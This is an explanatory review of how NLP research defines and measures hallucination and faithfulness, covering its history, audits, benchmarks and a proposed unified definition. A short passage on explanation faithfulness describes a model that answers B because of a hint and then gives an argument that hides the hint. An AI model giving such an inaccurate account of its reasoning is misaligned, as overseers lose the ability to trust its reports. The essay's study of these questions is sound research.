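# Why faithfulness and hallucination have no agreed definition or common measure in language research

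## What the terms mean and how their meanings multiplied

In research on language models, *hallucination* is a broad term for output that is false, unsupported or made up. Its usual opposites are *faithfulness* and *groundedness*. A grounded output is supported by evidence, though researchers differ on whether the model must also have used that evidence. They also disagree about what a faithful output must agree with and how closely, so one researcher can count a sentence as a hallucination when another does not.

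Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, illustrate this with Sherlock Holmes. A model receives a passage stating that Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and a question asking where he lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination because the answer contradicts the passage, while one who works on general-knowledge questions might not, because the answer is true.

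### What a model produces, and what there is to check it against

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. To produce a paragraph, the program predicts one word or piece, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure is the same for a summary, a translation or an answer to a question, but the user supplies different material for each task, so an evaluator has different material to check the output against.

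A summary can be checked against the document it summarises. Liu and colleagues invent a news article in which a company reports revenue of $2.1 billion and misses analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. If the summary reports that the company exceeded expectations, a reader needs only the article to find the mistake. Similarly, a translation can be checked against the original sentence, and the output of the related task of data-to-text generation, which turns a table of figures into prose, against the table.

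Faithfulness is harder to judge when a model answers from retrieved passages. A search component gives the model documents along with the user's question, but the question may contain assumptions that the documents contradict. In another of Liu and colleagues' cases, the user asks for the capital of Freedonia and places the country on the east coast, above New York. The retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country from the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. The model answers that the capital is "Freedstadt", on the eastern coast. This answer fits the question but conflicts with the document, so an evaluator has to decide which of the two the answer should be faithful to.

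When a model answers from memory, using only what it learned in training, the task supplies no source. Suppose a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers Haruki Murakami. The winner was Jon Fosse, but nothing in the prompt shows that, so the evaluator has to check outside records. Much of the trouble with the vocabulary arises because researchers worked out the standard definitions on tasks that supply a source, then applied them to tasks that do not.

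### From enlarged faces to bad translations

"Hallucination" entered computing as a description of something useful. Faces in surveillance footage are often tiny, and *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) presented an algorithm to enlarge them, for example from 12 by 16 pixels to 96 by 128. The algorithm learned from other photographs which fine detail tends to go with which coarse pattern, and filled that detail in. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated," Baker and Kanade wrote. They pointed with some pride to eyebrows and lips that appeared in the output although the input held little evidence for them. The method beat a standard interpolation technique by a wide margin on faces, but did worse than interpolation on miscellaneous photographs, mostly outdoor scenes. *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (Baker and Kanade, 2002) adopted "hallucination algorithm"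 as the name for this kind of method.

Histories of the term "hallucination" differ on where it began. Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024), in *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, identify Baker and Kanade's paper as the earliest documented use in machine learning. Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence "hallucinates"* gives an earlier origin, tracing the term from models of biological neurons in the 1970s to the computer scientist Eric Mjolsness's work on images in the mid-1980s. In both accounts, the early image researchers did not see hallucination as a problem.

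The word came into use for generated text in 2015. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Andrej Karpathy trained small networks to write one character at a time. (A recurrent network is an older design that carries an internal state from one step of a text to the next.) One network, trained on Wikipedia, produced a page of mock encyclopaedia text containing a Yahoo web address that did not exist, and Karpathy remarked with amusement that the model had just hallucinated it. Here "hallucinated" meant only "made up", since nobody had asked the network for a real address or given it a document to stick to.

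Machine translation researchers began using "hallucination" to name a fault, applying it to translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Prospect dates the change of attitude in language research to about 2017. Liu and colleagues describe early experiments in which changes to an input sentence made the output unrelated to it. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), most translation researchers use the term only when source and translation are completely disconnected. By that standard, a translation with one wrong date is an ordinary mistranslation. The standard was less demanding in image captioning, where a caption counted as a hallucination if it mentioned one object missing from the picture.

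### Summarisation and the unsupported span

Most later work builds on a definition from summarisation. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if it contains a span of one or more words that the input document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document do not count as hallucinations.

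They then sort hallucinations by where the material came from. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material from the document, while an *extrinsic* one adds material that the document does not contain. Their running example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just picked as their candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan, London and the office of mayor, but nothing there confirms that Khan had held the office, so the hallucination is intrinsic. Another system dated the election to 2016. This is extrinsic because the article gives no year for the election, although the date is correct and also appears in the summary written by the BBC's journalist.

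Maynez and colleagues call an addition like this a *factual hallucination*. They defend such additions because correct background knowledge can improve a summary. They also note that the field had reached no consensus on whether to tolerate them. They sometimes use "hallucinate" without implying a fault, as when they say that open-ended writing such as story generation "requires the model to hallucinate text".

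Their experiment shows how much the measured rate of hallucination depends on the definition. They took 500 BBC articles, each with five one-sentence summaries, four from different systems and one from the journalist. Three annotators marked the unsupported spans in each summary, and a summary counted as hallucinated if all three had marked at least one word in common. By this definition, between 73.1% and 79.3% of each system's summaries were hallucinated, as were 76.9% of the journalists' summaries.

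By this measure, professional journalists hallucinated about as often as the machines, because the BBC "summary" is really the article's introductory sentence and often contains facts that the rest of the text does not repeat. Intrinsic hallucinations were less common among the journalists, at 7.4%, than among the systems, at 16.9% to 19.9%. In a second round, the annotators could consult Wikipedia and Google, and they found over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations to be false. The journalists' were presumably true more often, but Maynez and colleagues did not measure the difference, because they reasonably presumed that the journalists' sentences were factual and left them out of that round.

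### Source faithfulness, factuality, intrinsic and extrinsic

That experiment involves two properties. *Source faithfulness* means that an output agrees with a text or data set the system received. *Factuality* means that an output agrees with the world, whatever the source contains. In the Holmes case, "221B Baker Street" is faithful to the source, and "no real address" is factual.

Ji and colleagues follow Maynez and colleagues in tying factuality to world knowledge. But they point to other work that takes the source document as the standard of fact, and so uses "factuality" to mean faithfulness to the source.

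The meanings of *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* have also shifted. In the now usual sense, which Ji and colleagues set out, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) gives the example of a document that mentions an earthquake in 2020. A summary that dates the earthquake to 2015 contains an intrinsic hallucination, and a summary that includes a sentence about a flood, which the document never mentions, contains an extrinsic one.

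This definition resembles the 2020 one but sorts some cases differently. Maynez and colleagues asked where the material came from, while Ji and colleagues ask whether the source contradicts the statement. In the "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" example, the article neither confirms nor rules out that Khan had been mayor, so a span that was intrinsic in 2020 becomes extrinsic under the later definition. Another system called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith". Maynez and colleagues label "Nigel" extrinsic because the name appears nowhere in the article. An annotator looking for contradictions could well label it intrinsic, since the article gives the candidate's name as Zac. Counts of "intrinsic hallucinations" from papers that use different definitions are therefore not directly comparable, even when the overall hallucination rates are.

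### How "source" came to include the world

Ji and colleagues surveyed summarisation, dialogue, question answering, data-to-text generation, translation and captioning, and needed a definition of hallucination that covered them all. They chose "generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which they called the most inclusive and standard definition in the field. Content can meet either of two criteria, and only unfaithfulness has to be judged against a source.

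The source depends on the task. In summarisation it is the document, and in data-to-text generation it is the table. In dialogue it is the earlier conversation, an external text about the topic, or both. Researchers tolerate more invention in dialogue because they also want the system to be engaging. For question answering, Ji and colleagues write that the source is "the world knowledge". In one of their examples, a user asks for information about the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and the answer describes it as an index of 30 major US stock *indexes*, when it is an index of 30 companies' stocks. They class the error as intrinsic, meaning that it contradicts the source, although the user provided only the question.

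The survey is somewhat inconsistent about what counts as the source. In question answering, it uses world knowledge. But language models sometimes reproduce private details from their training data, such as a real person's email address, and Ji and colleagues count this as a form of hallucination because the address is not in the input. A researcher who checked outputs against the world would find no error if the address was accurate.

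Liu and colleagues see the survey as a turning point. Its wording still gives priority to a provided source, but they argue that in practice both the survey and many later papers use "source" to include knowledge bases or general world knowledge. In much of the work that followed, "hallucination" came to mean fluent text that is factually wrong, often with no statement of what the text was judged against. They propose that every evaluation specify its reference, meaning whatever it checks the output against.

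The public learned the word in this last sense. According to Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, it became widely used with the launch of ChatGPT, as a name for the factual mistakes that models make. In January 2023 the *New York Times* wrote that a chatbot might say Mark Twain's jumping frog could talk, and that AI researchers call such untruths hallucination. Grammarphobia's *Can a chatbot hallucinate?* (2023), a column on English usage, pointed out that this is close to what the word first meant. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, before it came to mean seeing things that are not there, "hallucinate" meant to blunder or be mistaken. One writer in 1652 applied it to fortune-tellers whose predictions were wrong.

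General usage has since become even looser. According to a commentary from the United Nations University, "hallucination" is the usual term in the media and much of the technology industry for factually incorrect output, and it misleads people by treating a technical flaw as a human experience. *Why "Hallucination"?*, an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, uses the word for any output that does not match what the user wanted or expected, which, taken literally, would include a correct answer that the user did not like. Some researchers have proposed "confabulation" or "fabrication" instead. A new name might remove the comparison with human perception, but it would not settle whether the term covers true statements that are unsupported.

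### The other meaning of "faithful"

In research on explaining what models do, "faithful" has a second technical meaning. *Explanation faithfulness* means that a stated explanation agrees with the process by which the model reached its answer. For example, a user might ask a multiple-choice question and hint that the answer is B. If the model answers B because of the hint, then gives an argument for B that never mentions it, the explanation is unfaithful, even if every sentence in it is true and agrees with any document the user supplied.

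Research on *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, uses both meanings. Like any other output, this text can be checked against a source. It also appears to describe how the model reached its answer, so a researcher can ask whether that description is accurate. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of methods for grading such text, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) found "faithfulness" used in both senses. They report that the most common definition is logical consistency with the question and earlier steps, but that other authors mean "accurately representing the model's internal reasoning process".

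Extending one of the survey's examples shows how much these meanings differ. A question states that Albert Einstein died in 1955, but a reasoning step gives the year as 1965. The step is unfaithful to the source. If the model then used 1965 to work out its answer, the chain of thought is still faithful as an explanation, because it accurately records a faulty process. The hint case is the reverse, since the text contains no errors but does not show what produced the answer.

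Lee and Hockenmaier try to organize the existing terms under four criteria of their own: groundedness in the question and any supplied evidence, validity of each step, coherence of the sequence, and usefulness for reaching the right answer. "Hallucination" in Ji and colleagues' sense includes "unfaithful" content, which falls under groundedness, and "nonsensical" content, which falls under validity and coherence. Some authors, however, use the word only for failures of groundedness. Source faithfulness, as commonly defined, covers groundedness and validity.

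They place explanation faithfulness under coherence because a final answer is unfaithful if the preceding steps do not support it. This seems to give the written steps too much credit. Steps that fail to support the answer are good evidence that it came from somewhere else, but steps that do support it are much weaker evidence that the model relied on them. In the hint case, the argument for B does support B, so even a close reading would not expose the problem. This is why researchers who study explanation faithfulness usually intervene on the model or its input instead of only grading the text.

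## How often papers define hallucination, and how

The disagreement would matter less if most researchers stated which meaning they had in mind. To find out how many do, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of research on language processing. They searched for "hallucination", "fabrication" and "confabulations" and found 164 papers released up to 19 April 2024. They kept 103 after dropping those that had little to do with the subject or only mentioned it in passing.

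Of the 103 papers, 44 (42.7%) define hallucination and 87 measure it, so at least 43 measure it without defining it.

### Thirty-one frameworks

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues broke the definitions down into eight attributes. Fluency, plausibility and confidence describe how the text sounds. The other five describe what is wrong with it: the text is intrinsic or extrinsic (as defined above), non-factual, unfaithful or nonsensical. The researchers counted 31 distinct "frameworks" that combine these attributes in different ways. One defines hallucination as false information that the input does not support, and another defines it as a very confident but incorrect assertion.

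The count of 31 frameworks probably exaggerates the disagreement. According to the audit, 29 papers follow an established framework (28% of the total, although the audit gives 27%). If those 29 are all among the 44 that define the term, only 15 papers have their own definition, too few to account for 31 frameworks. Perhaps authors often reword a borrowed definition. One example in the audit, "plausible-sounding but unfaithful or nonsensical information", is close to the definition in Ji and colleagues' survey, with plausibility added. However, the audit's glossary explains "plausibility" as how far a text appears incorrect or unbelievable, roughly the opposite of what "plausible-sounding" means in that example.

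Definitions of hallucination differ between tasks. In summarisation (16 papers) and data-to-text generation (14), they mostly cover intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, so they compare the output with its source. Definitions in translation (12) focus on extrinsic hallucination and rarely mention the intrinsic kind. In conversational AI, the largest group with 38 papers, definitions also include non-factuality, because a reply should agree with both the earlier conversation and real-world facts. Papers on data augmentation, which generates extra training examples, often don't define hallucination at all.

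Measurement methods vary as much as the definitions. About 35% of the papers that measure hallucination use statistical scores. They use 25 different ones, including ROUGE, which counts the words an output shares with a reference text. Another 26% use special datasets or trained models, 10% use human judges alone, and 28% combine human judgement with statistics.

### What a missing definition means

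A paper may have a clear standard for hallucination without defining the word. Some captioning papers, for example, report CHAIR, a score based on the objects that a caption mentions but the picture does not contain. A reader who knows the score knows what counted as a hallucination. Readers can therefore still interpret the results of some of the 59 papers in which the audit found no definition.

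*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveys 64 human evaluations of hallucination from major language conferences and journals, and finds that only five lack a definition. That is a much smaller share than in the earlier audit. I expect the choice of papers explains much of the difference, because researchers who ask people to label hallucinations have to tell them what to look for.

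Schmidtová and colleagues also accepted very vague statements as definitions. They quote one set of instructions in which a score of 0 means "no stuff that is not factual". They could not tell what the annotators had checked the output against in 11 papers, at least six of which must have had a definition.

Both teams classified the papers themselves. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had at least three people review each classification, while Schmidtová and colleagues assigned one reader to each paper and had two authors recheck the results. Both teams found their papers by keyword search, so a paper that calls the same fault "factual inconsistency" and never mentions hallucination would not appear in either sample. Neither audit therefore measures how well the field defines the fault under its other names.

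### Any error, or only a confident one

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, examined what the definitions require. They collected the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, 91 in all, and gave each paper one of four labels:

| What counts as a hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any factually incorrect output, however confident | 36 | 40% |
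| Only a confident or plausible factual error | 32 | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to a supplied document or context | 19 | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

Three quarters of these papers define hallucination as factual error of some kind. In Schmidtová and colleagues' survey of human evaluations, only seven papers checked outputs against knowledge from outside the source. A difference in the samples could explain this contrast, since nearly half of the surveyed evaluations concerned summarisation, where annotators have a source document to consult. Neither figure can be generalised to language research as a whole.

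None of the four labels covers a paper without a definition, so Kim and colleagues presumably inferred some definitions from what the papers did. That is reasonable, but it makes their percentages hard to compare with the 42.7% in the earlier audit. They also cite that audit to claim that the share of papers defining the term has fallen steadily since 2021. The audit does not support this claim because it gives no yearly figures for definitions.

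Kim and colleagues then surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Of these, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work had done so. The sample is small, though, and "uncertainty" here covers both a model's statement that it is unsure and a researcher's estimate of the model's uncertainty. An author could separate hallucination from one and not the other. Kim and colleagues also have a position to defend, since they go on to argue that only confident errors should count as hallucinations.

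The same authors chose which dimensions matter most for classifying hallucinations. Nineteen picked whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies it, 18 picked whether the error comes from training or from generating the answer, and few picked the type of task. In practice, though, definitions differ by task, perhaps because evaluators can identify a model's task more easily than the cause of its error.

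### Definitions outside language research

Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched 14 databases covering medicine, computing and other fields. They extracted 333 definitions from about 3,750 records dated between January 2013 and October 2023. More than half come from papers on academia (88) or health (82). Hardly any of the definitions they found from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 came from outside computer science.

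Definitions differ even within a single task. In translation, some researchers count only output that is unrelated to the input, while others count any output that is fluent but inadequate. Another definition counts any output that contains more information than the reference translation, which would include a translation with a helpful explanatory phrase added.

Maleki and colleagues kept only records that contained a definition, so their review cannot show how often authors omit one. They also used ChatGPT 3.5 to summarise the definitions in each field. The summaries sound much alike, repeatedly mentioning accuracy and reliability, so the individual definitions are better evidence of how usage varies.

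### What practitioners understand by the word

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also ran a survey alongside their audit. They recruited people by email, on social media and through 15 randomly chosen American universities, and received 171 usable responses, although the percentages they report fit a total of 162. About three quarters of respondents worked in academia and a fifth in industry. Most worked directly on language processing, but 51 did not specialise in AI.

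Respondents defined hallucination in their own words, and the researchers sorted their answers into 12 frameworks. Most answers concerned factual accuracy or faithfulness to the input, and few distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic hallucination. One academic wrote, "When the model confidently states something that is not true". The most common view among non-specialists was that the system produces false information. Over 92% of respondents considered hallucination a weakness, although about 12% connected it with creativity.

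The survey also asked whether respondents preferred another name. About 54% either preferred "hallucination" or had no alternative to offer, so some of them may not have approved of the word. The most popular alternative was "fabrication". The paper reports its support as 40.46%, apparently of the remaining responses, which would be about 18% of all respondents. Kim and colleagues, however, quote the figure as the share of researchers who prefer the term. Either way, the question may have raised the number by offering "fabrications" and "confabulations" as examples.

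### Whether to replace the word

Many objections to the term "hallucination" come from medicine. Maleki and colleagues describe a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* article in which Østergaard and colleagues argue that a program without senses cannot hallucinate, that its errors come from data and prompts, not from the absence of a stimulus, and that naming a defect after a symptom stigmatises people with mental illness. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, share the concern about stigma and prefer "AI misinformation".

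"Fabrication" avoids the psychiatric association, and Maleki and colleagues consider it a viable replacement. One survey respondent liked it because "hallucination" makes a model sound human. Another objected that fabricating means making something up on purpose, and preferred "confabulation", which means producing a false memory without intending to deceive. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023) also argues for "confabulation", because hallucination is a sensory experience, while confabulation can arise when someone answers a question. Confabulation is closer to what a chatbot does when it invents a reference. But it is a clinical term too, so using it does little to answer the objection about stigma.

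Other critics think both words wrongly suggest a malfunction. Bergstrom and Ogbunu (2023), in *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting*, argued that chatbots are not breaking down when they assert falsehoods. Hicks, Humphries and Slater developed the idea in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of a bullshitter as someone who does not care whether a statement is true. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they contrast language models with Macbeth, whose eyesight normally tells him about the world but fails when he sees a dagger. A language model predicts likely words in the same way whether the result is true or false, so on their view a false answer is not a failure of something that usually tracks the truth. They also worry that talk of hallucination attributes agency to the program and so shifts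 blame away from its programmers and users.

They accept that, on this view, a chatbot is bullshitting even when its answer is true. That may describe the technology fairly, but it makes the word useless for counting errors, since every output would qualify. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues for a definition that could apply to some models and not others. On this definition, a model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, and suitable guardrails could prevent this. An evaluator would still need to know how the model produced the answer, because the text alone would not show whether the model had assessed it.

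Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three metaphors. A metaphor is supposed to explain something unfamiliar through something better understood. It can fail because the two things are too different, because it is unclear which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other, or because the supposedly familiar thing is itself obscure. Their example of the last problem is "Life is hell", since people probably understand life better than hell. They ask what anyone would lose by giving up mental metaphors and speaking of factual mistakes. The change would probably lose very little for factual errors, but "factual mistakes" would not cover statements that are true but unsupported.

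The 2026 psychiatry paper *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* supports keeping the comparison with human minds. It argues that people and language models both fill gaps in incomplete information, and that studying their errors together could help psychiatry as well as AI development. Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term because they think "confabulation" properly describes only one kind of hallucination, errors that come from missing or inaccessible knowledge.

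Even the narrower word "confabulation" has conflicting technical definitions. For Kim and colleagues, a confabulation is an error that persists however one rewords the question or adjusts the model's settings. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* reports that Farquhar and colleagues reserve the term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily when someone repeats the same question. If a model names the same wrong city every time a user asks for a country's capital, only Kim and colleagues would call this a confabulation. If the model instead gets the capital right on some attempts and wrong on others, purely by chance, only Farquhar and colleagues would use the term.

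## What the output is checked against

Whatever the fault is called, an evaluator needs a reference to decide which outputs to count. Researchers have used at least five: a source document, retrieved passages, the world, an agent's environment and the model's training data. As Liu and colleagues point out, most definitions rely on a reference without stating it. This is probably because one choice seems obvious to people working on a given task.

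### Which task suggested which reference

In summarisation, translation and data-to-text generation, the source is the obvious reference for checking the output, because the reader wants to know what the source contains. Retrieved passages became a reference when developers began attaching search tools to models. These passages resemble a source document, but a user who asks a question usually wants a true answer, and the passages are only a means of finding it.

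When a model answers from memory, the natural reference is the world, but in practice evaluators use an answer key, and keys contain mistakes. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found incorrect labels in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, and produced a corrected set of 1,000. For the memory test in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had three annotators check each answer, and corrected or dropped any question whose answer online sources disputed, so the test covers only facts on which sources agree.

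In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) pick one "source of truth" for each task, such as the Python Package Index for software packages and the Semantic Scholar database for academic references. They acknowledge that someone else could pick another source, or read the same one differently, and reach different verdicts.

An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a web browser, can make mistakes that checking its output against an encyclopaedia would not reveal. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to message two colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tries to open a conversation with Mark Johnson. The click fails and Mike's conversation stays on screen, but the agent carries on as if the click had worked and sends Mark's password to Mike. To catch such errors, the researchers check an action against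 the agent's instructions, its earlier actions and what it can currently observe. Because agents rarely follow the same path twice, they freeze the situation just before the risky step and ask each model for the next action.

### Training data as the reference

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with either the input or the model's training data, both of which the model has had access to. It treats factuality as a separate problem because judging it requires an outside authority, which can be hard to define and sometimes controversial.

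Bang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the latest Summer Olympics. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that the Games took place in Tokyo in 2021. By late 2024 this was wrong, because Paris had since hosted the Games, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another case, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. Here they count the answer "Paris" as a hallucination, although the Games did take place there.

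This division helps developers choose a remedy, since a model with outdated knowledge needs new information and a model that invents answers needs to learn when to decline.

It also means that a model is not hallucinating when it repeats a popular misconception from its training data. Bang and colleagues accept this. They argue that TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat human falsehoods, measures factuality and that other researchers are wrong to use it as a hallucination test.

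Ravichander and colleagues, by contrast, count such errors as hallucinations and try to trace their origins. They searched OLMo's training data for the names of 73 nonexistent software packages that appeared in code the model wrote, and found 28 of them. Across the models they studied, such names sometimes came from a programmer's private project or from a package that no longer exists. It is debatable whether the training data "supports" a name that never appears there as a public package, so even Bang and colleagues' definition requires some judgement.

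The larger difficulty is that many developers do not disclose their training data. Bang and colleagues mostly use Wikipedia instead, assuming most advanced models have trained on it. They generate new questions from Wikipedia pages and count wrong answers as hallucinations. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) defends the use of Wikipedia as a "documented approximation" of what the training data covers.

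However, the substitution removes much of the difference between hallucination and factuality. Cheng and colleagues' memory test also uses short questions with answers in Wikipedia, chosen for the same reason, but they call what it measures factuality. And if a model repeats a falsehood from another website in its training data, Bang and colleagues' test would count the answer as a hallucination, although their definition would not.

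Another of their tests mostly avoids this problem by using questions about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. No training data should support a description of the shop, so any description is an invention. The 13 models they tested responded as if the nonexistent things were real in 7% to 86% of cases.

Bang and colleagues change the meaning of "extrinsic" again. They keep Ji and colleagues' definition but also require the statement to be inconsistent with the training data. A true addition to a summary therefore stops being extrinsic if the model learned it in training. It may become intrinsic instead, because their definition of "intrinsic" includes content that the input does not support.

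Other researchers have adopted these categories. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), for example, uses Bang and colleagues' questions to test for extrinsic hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with "training data or reality". This definition doesn't settle whether the Tokyo answer is an extrinsic hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data but not with reality.

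### When the source and the world disagree

An evaluator can often ignore the difference between source faithfulness and factuality when the source is accurate, but not when it is wrong. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of summaries by language models, gives the example of a passage in which water has a smell. In a summary of that passage, "water is odorless" counts as a hallucination by the benchmark's definition, even though it is true.

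FaithEval, a test that Bang and colleagues include in their benchmark, has a set of passages that deliberately contradict common knowledge. A model passes only if it gives the answer in the passage, but Bang and colleagues report that models often answer from what they already know. This is a failure if the user wants to know what the passage contains, but it could be the best response if the user is asking about a medicine and the passage has the wrong dose.

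Bang and colleagues therefore advise deciding, for each application, whether following the instruction or getting the facts right matters more. Cheng and colleagues put that decision in the prompt by telling the model which reference applies. In one of their tests, they supply a document and instruct the model to answer from it alone.

### A definition that leaves the reference open

Liu and colleagues try to fit all these choices into one definition. It has four components:

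- The **reference world**, *W*, is whatever the evaluator treats as the truth. Formally it consists of a set of possible states, a set of possible histories (instructions, conversations, logs) and rules about which states and histories can go together. In practice it could be a document, a database or a chess program.
- The **view function**, *V*, picks out the part of *W* that the model can see for a given input *x*. For a summary this is the whole article. For a question answered from memory, it is nothing.
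- The **conflict policy**, *P*, settles which information wins when sources disagree, for example "retrieved documents override memory".
- The **truth function**, *T*, gives each claim one of three values: true, false or unknown.

The evaluator breaks the output *y* into a set of claims, *C*(*y*), and applies *T* to each. The output hallucinates if at least one claim comes out false:

*y* hallucinates under (*W*, *P*) if and only if some claim *c* in *C*(*y*) has *T*(*x*, *c*) = false.

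This condition does not include *V*, so the answer in the Nobel Prize example counts as a hallucination even though the model could not see any record naming Jon Fosse. *V* helps explain the error and matters when comparing tests that show models different amounts of information. The definition also labels whole outputs, so an answer with one false claim gets the same label as an answer with ten. Calculating a rate per claim requires counting the false claims separately.

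The Sherlock Holmes case shows how the components work together. The model's answer contains two claims, that Holmes is a fictional character and that he has no real address.

| | The passage as reference | The actual world as reference |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | What the passage contains | Real-world facts |
| *V* | The passage | The passage, plus the model's memory |
| *P* | The passage overrides outside knowledge | Real-world facts override the passage |
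| "Holmes is a fictional character" | Unknown | True |
| "Holmes has no real address" | False | True |
| Does the output hallucinate? | Yes | No |

The verdicts also depend on how the evaluator interprets the claims. Suppose "no real address" means no address outside the story. The passage does not contradict that, so the evaluator labels the claim unknown and no longer counts it as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that extracting claims is a design choice, and ask evaluators to make it open to inspection.

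They also argue that, without an agreed definition, it is hard to answer basic questions such as whether language models could ever stop hallucinating. For example, Cossio summarises a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate. The reference in this proof is a function that assigns one correct output to every possible input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it differs from the function on at least one input. The proof then constructs a function that differs from the model in this way. This shows that no model can match every possible reference. It does not show that a model must make mistakes about a particular document, because the constructed function need not resemble any reference that people care about.

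### Equal rates for different claims

Suppose a model answers a question using a supplied document, and an evaluator divides the answer into ten claims.

| Number of claims | In the source? | True in the world? | Unsupported | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | Yes | | |
| 1 | Yes | No | | ✓ |
| 1 | No | Yes | ✓ | |
| 1 | No | No | ✓ | ✓ |
| 1 | No, the source contradicts it | No | ✓ | ✓ |

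An evaluator who checks ten claims against the source finds three unsupported, and one who checks them against facts about the world finds three false. Both report a hallucination rate of 30%, but only two claims are on both lists. If the developer deletes every claim on one list, seven claims remain, including one from the other list.

Real summaries contain a similar mixture. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar details in 800 machine-written summaries of BBC articles. The articles did not support 917 of these details, or 32%. Of those 917, 441 were true, 55 misrepresented something in the article, and the annotators labelled the other 421 non-factual, a label that included details they could neither confirm nor refute online. So at most 476 of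 the unsupported details, or 17% of all the details labelled, were false. The annotators did not check whether the supported details were true, so these figures exclude errors copied from the articles.

Cao and colleagues found that about half of the added details were true, whereas Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Part of the gap is probably due to how the two studies judged factuality. Maynez and colleagues' annotators accepted a summary as factual only if they could confirm everything in it, so one false detail could fail a summary with several true ones. Cao and colleagues judged each detail separately, and they also studied a newer system.

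A change of reference can also change which system looks better. In Maynez and colleagues' experiment, 63.3% of summaries by the PTGEN system contained an extrinsic hallucination, compared with 64.1% for the BERTS2S system. But 6.6% of BERTS2S's hallucinations were factual, against 2.2% of PTGEN's, so BERTS2S does better if the evaluator accepts true additions. The first two percentages differ by only about four summaries in 500, so this reversal is weak evidence about which system is better.

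Cheng and colleagues' results from December 2025 show much larger differences. OpenAI's o3 came fourth out of 15 models at answering from memory, with 57.1% accuracy, but second to last at keeping to a supplied document, with 36.2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came ninth from memory (30.7%) and second with a document (69.9%). The tests differ in more than the reference they use. The memory test requires a short fact and the document test a long response, and the memory test includes only questions that five other models had all failed. Still, a buyer who used memory scores to choose a model for summarising contracts could choose badly.

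### Whether the definition covers earlier ones

Liu and colleagues write that their definition subsumes earlier ones, but whether it covers unsupported additions depends on how the evaluator sets it up. Suppose the source is the reference for the ten-claim answer, and it supports seven claims, contradicts one and doesn't address two. The two unaddressed claims are labeled "unknown", and only "false" claims count, so the hallucination rate is 10%. Maynez and colleagues' definition would also count the two unaddressed claims, giving a rate of 30%.

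Liu and colleagues' Freedonia example works this way. The model's answer names a capital and gives the country a population of two million. Liu and colleagues label the population claim unknown because the retrieved document contains no population figure. The answer still counts as a hallucination, but only because its claims about the capital are false.

An evaluator can recover the older count by adding a rule that the source is complete, so anything it does not support is false. Logicians call this a closed-world assumption. Liu and colleagues include this rule in their company-earnings example, where the article is "a complete and authoritative description of the events". However, both claims they mark false contradict the article, so they would count as false even without the rule.

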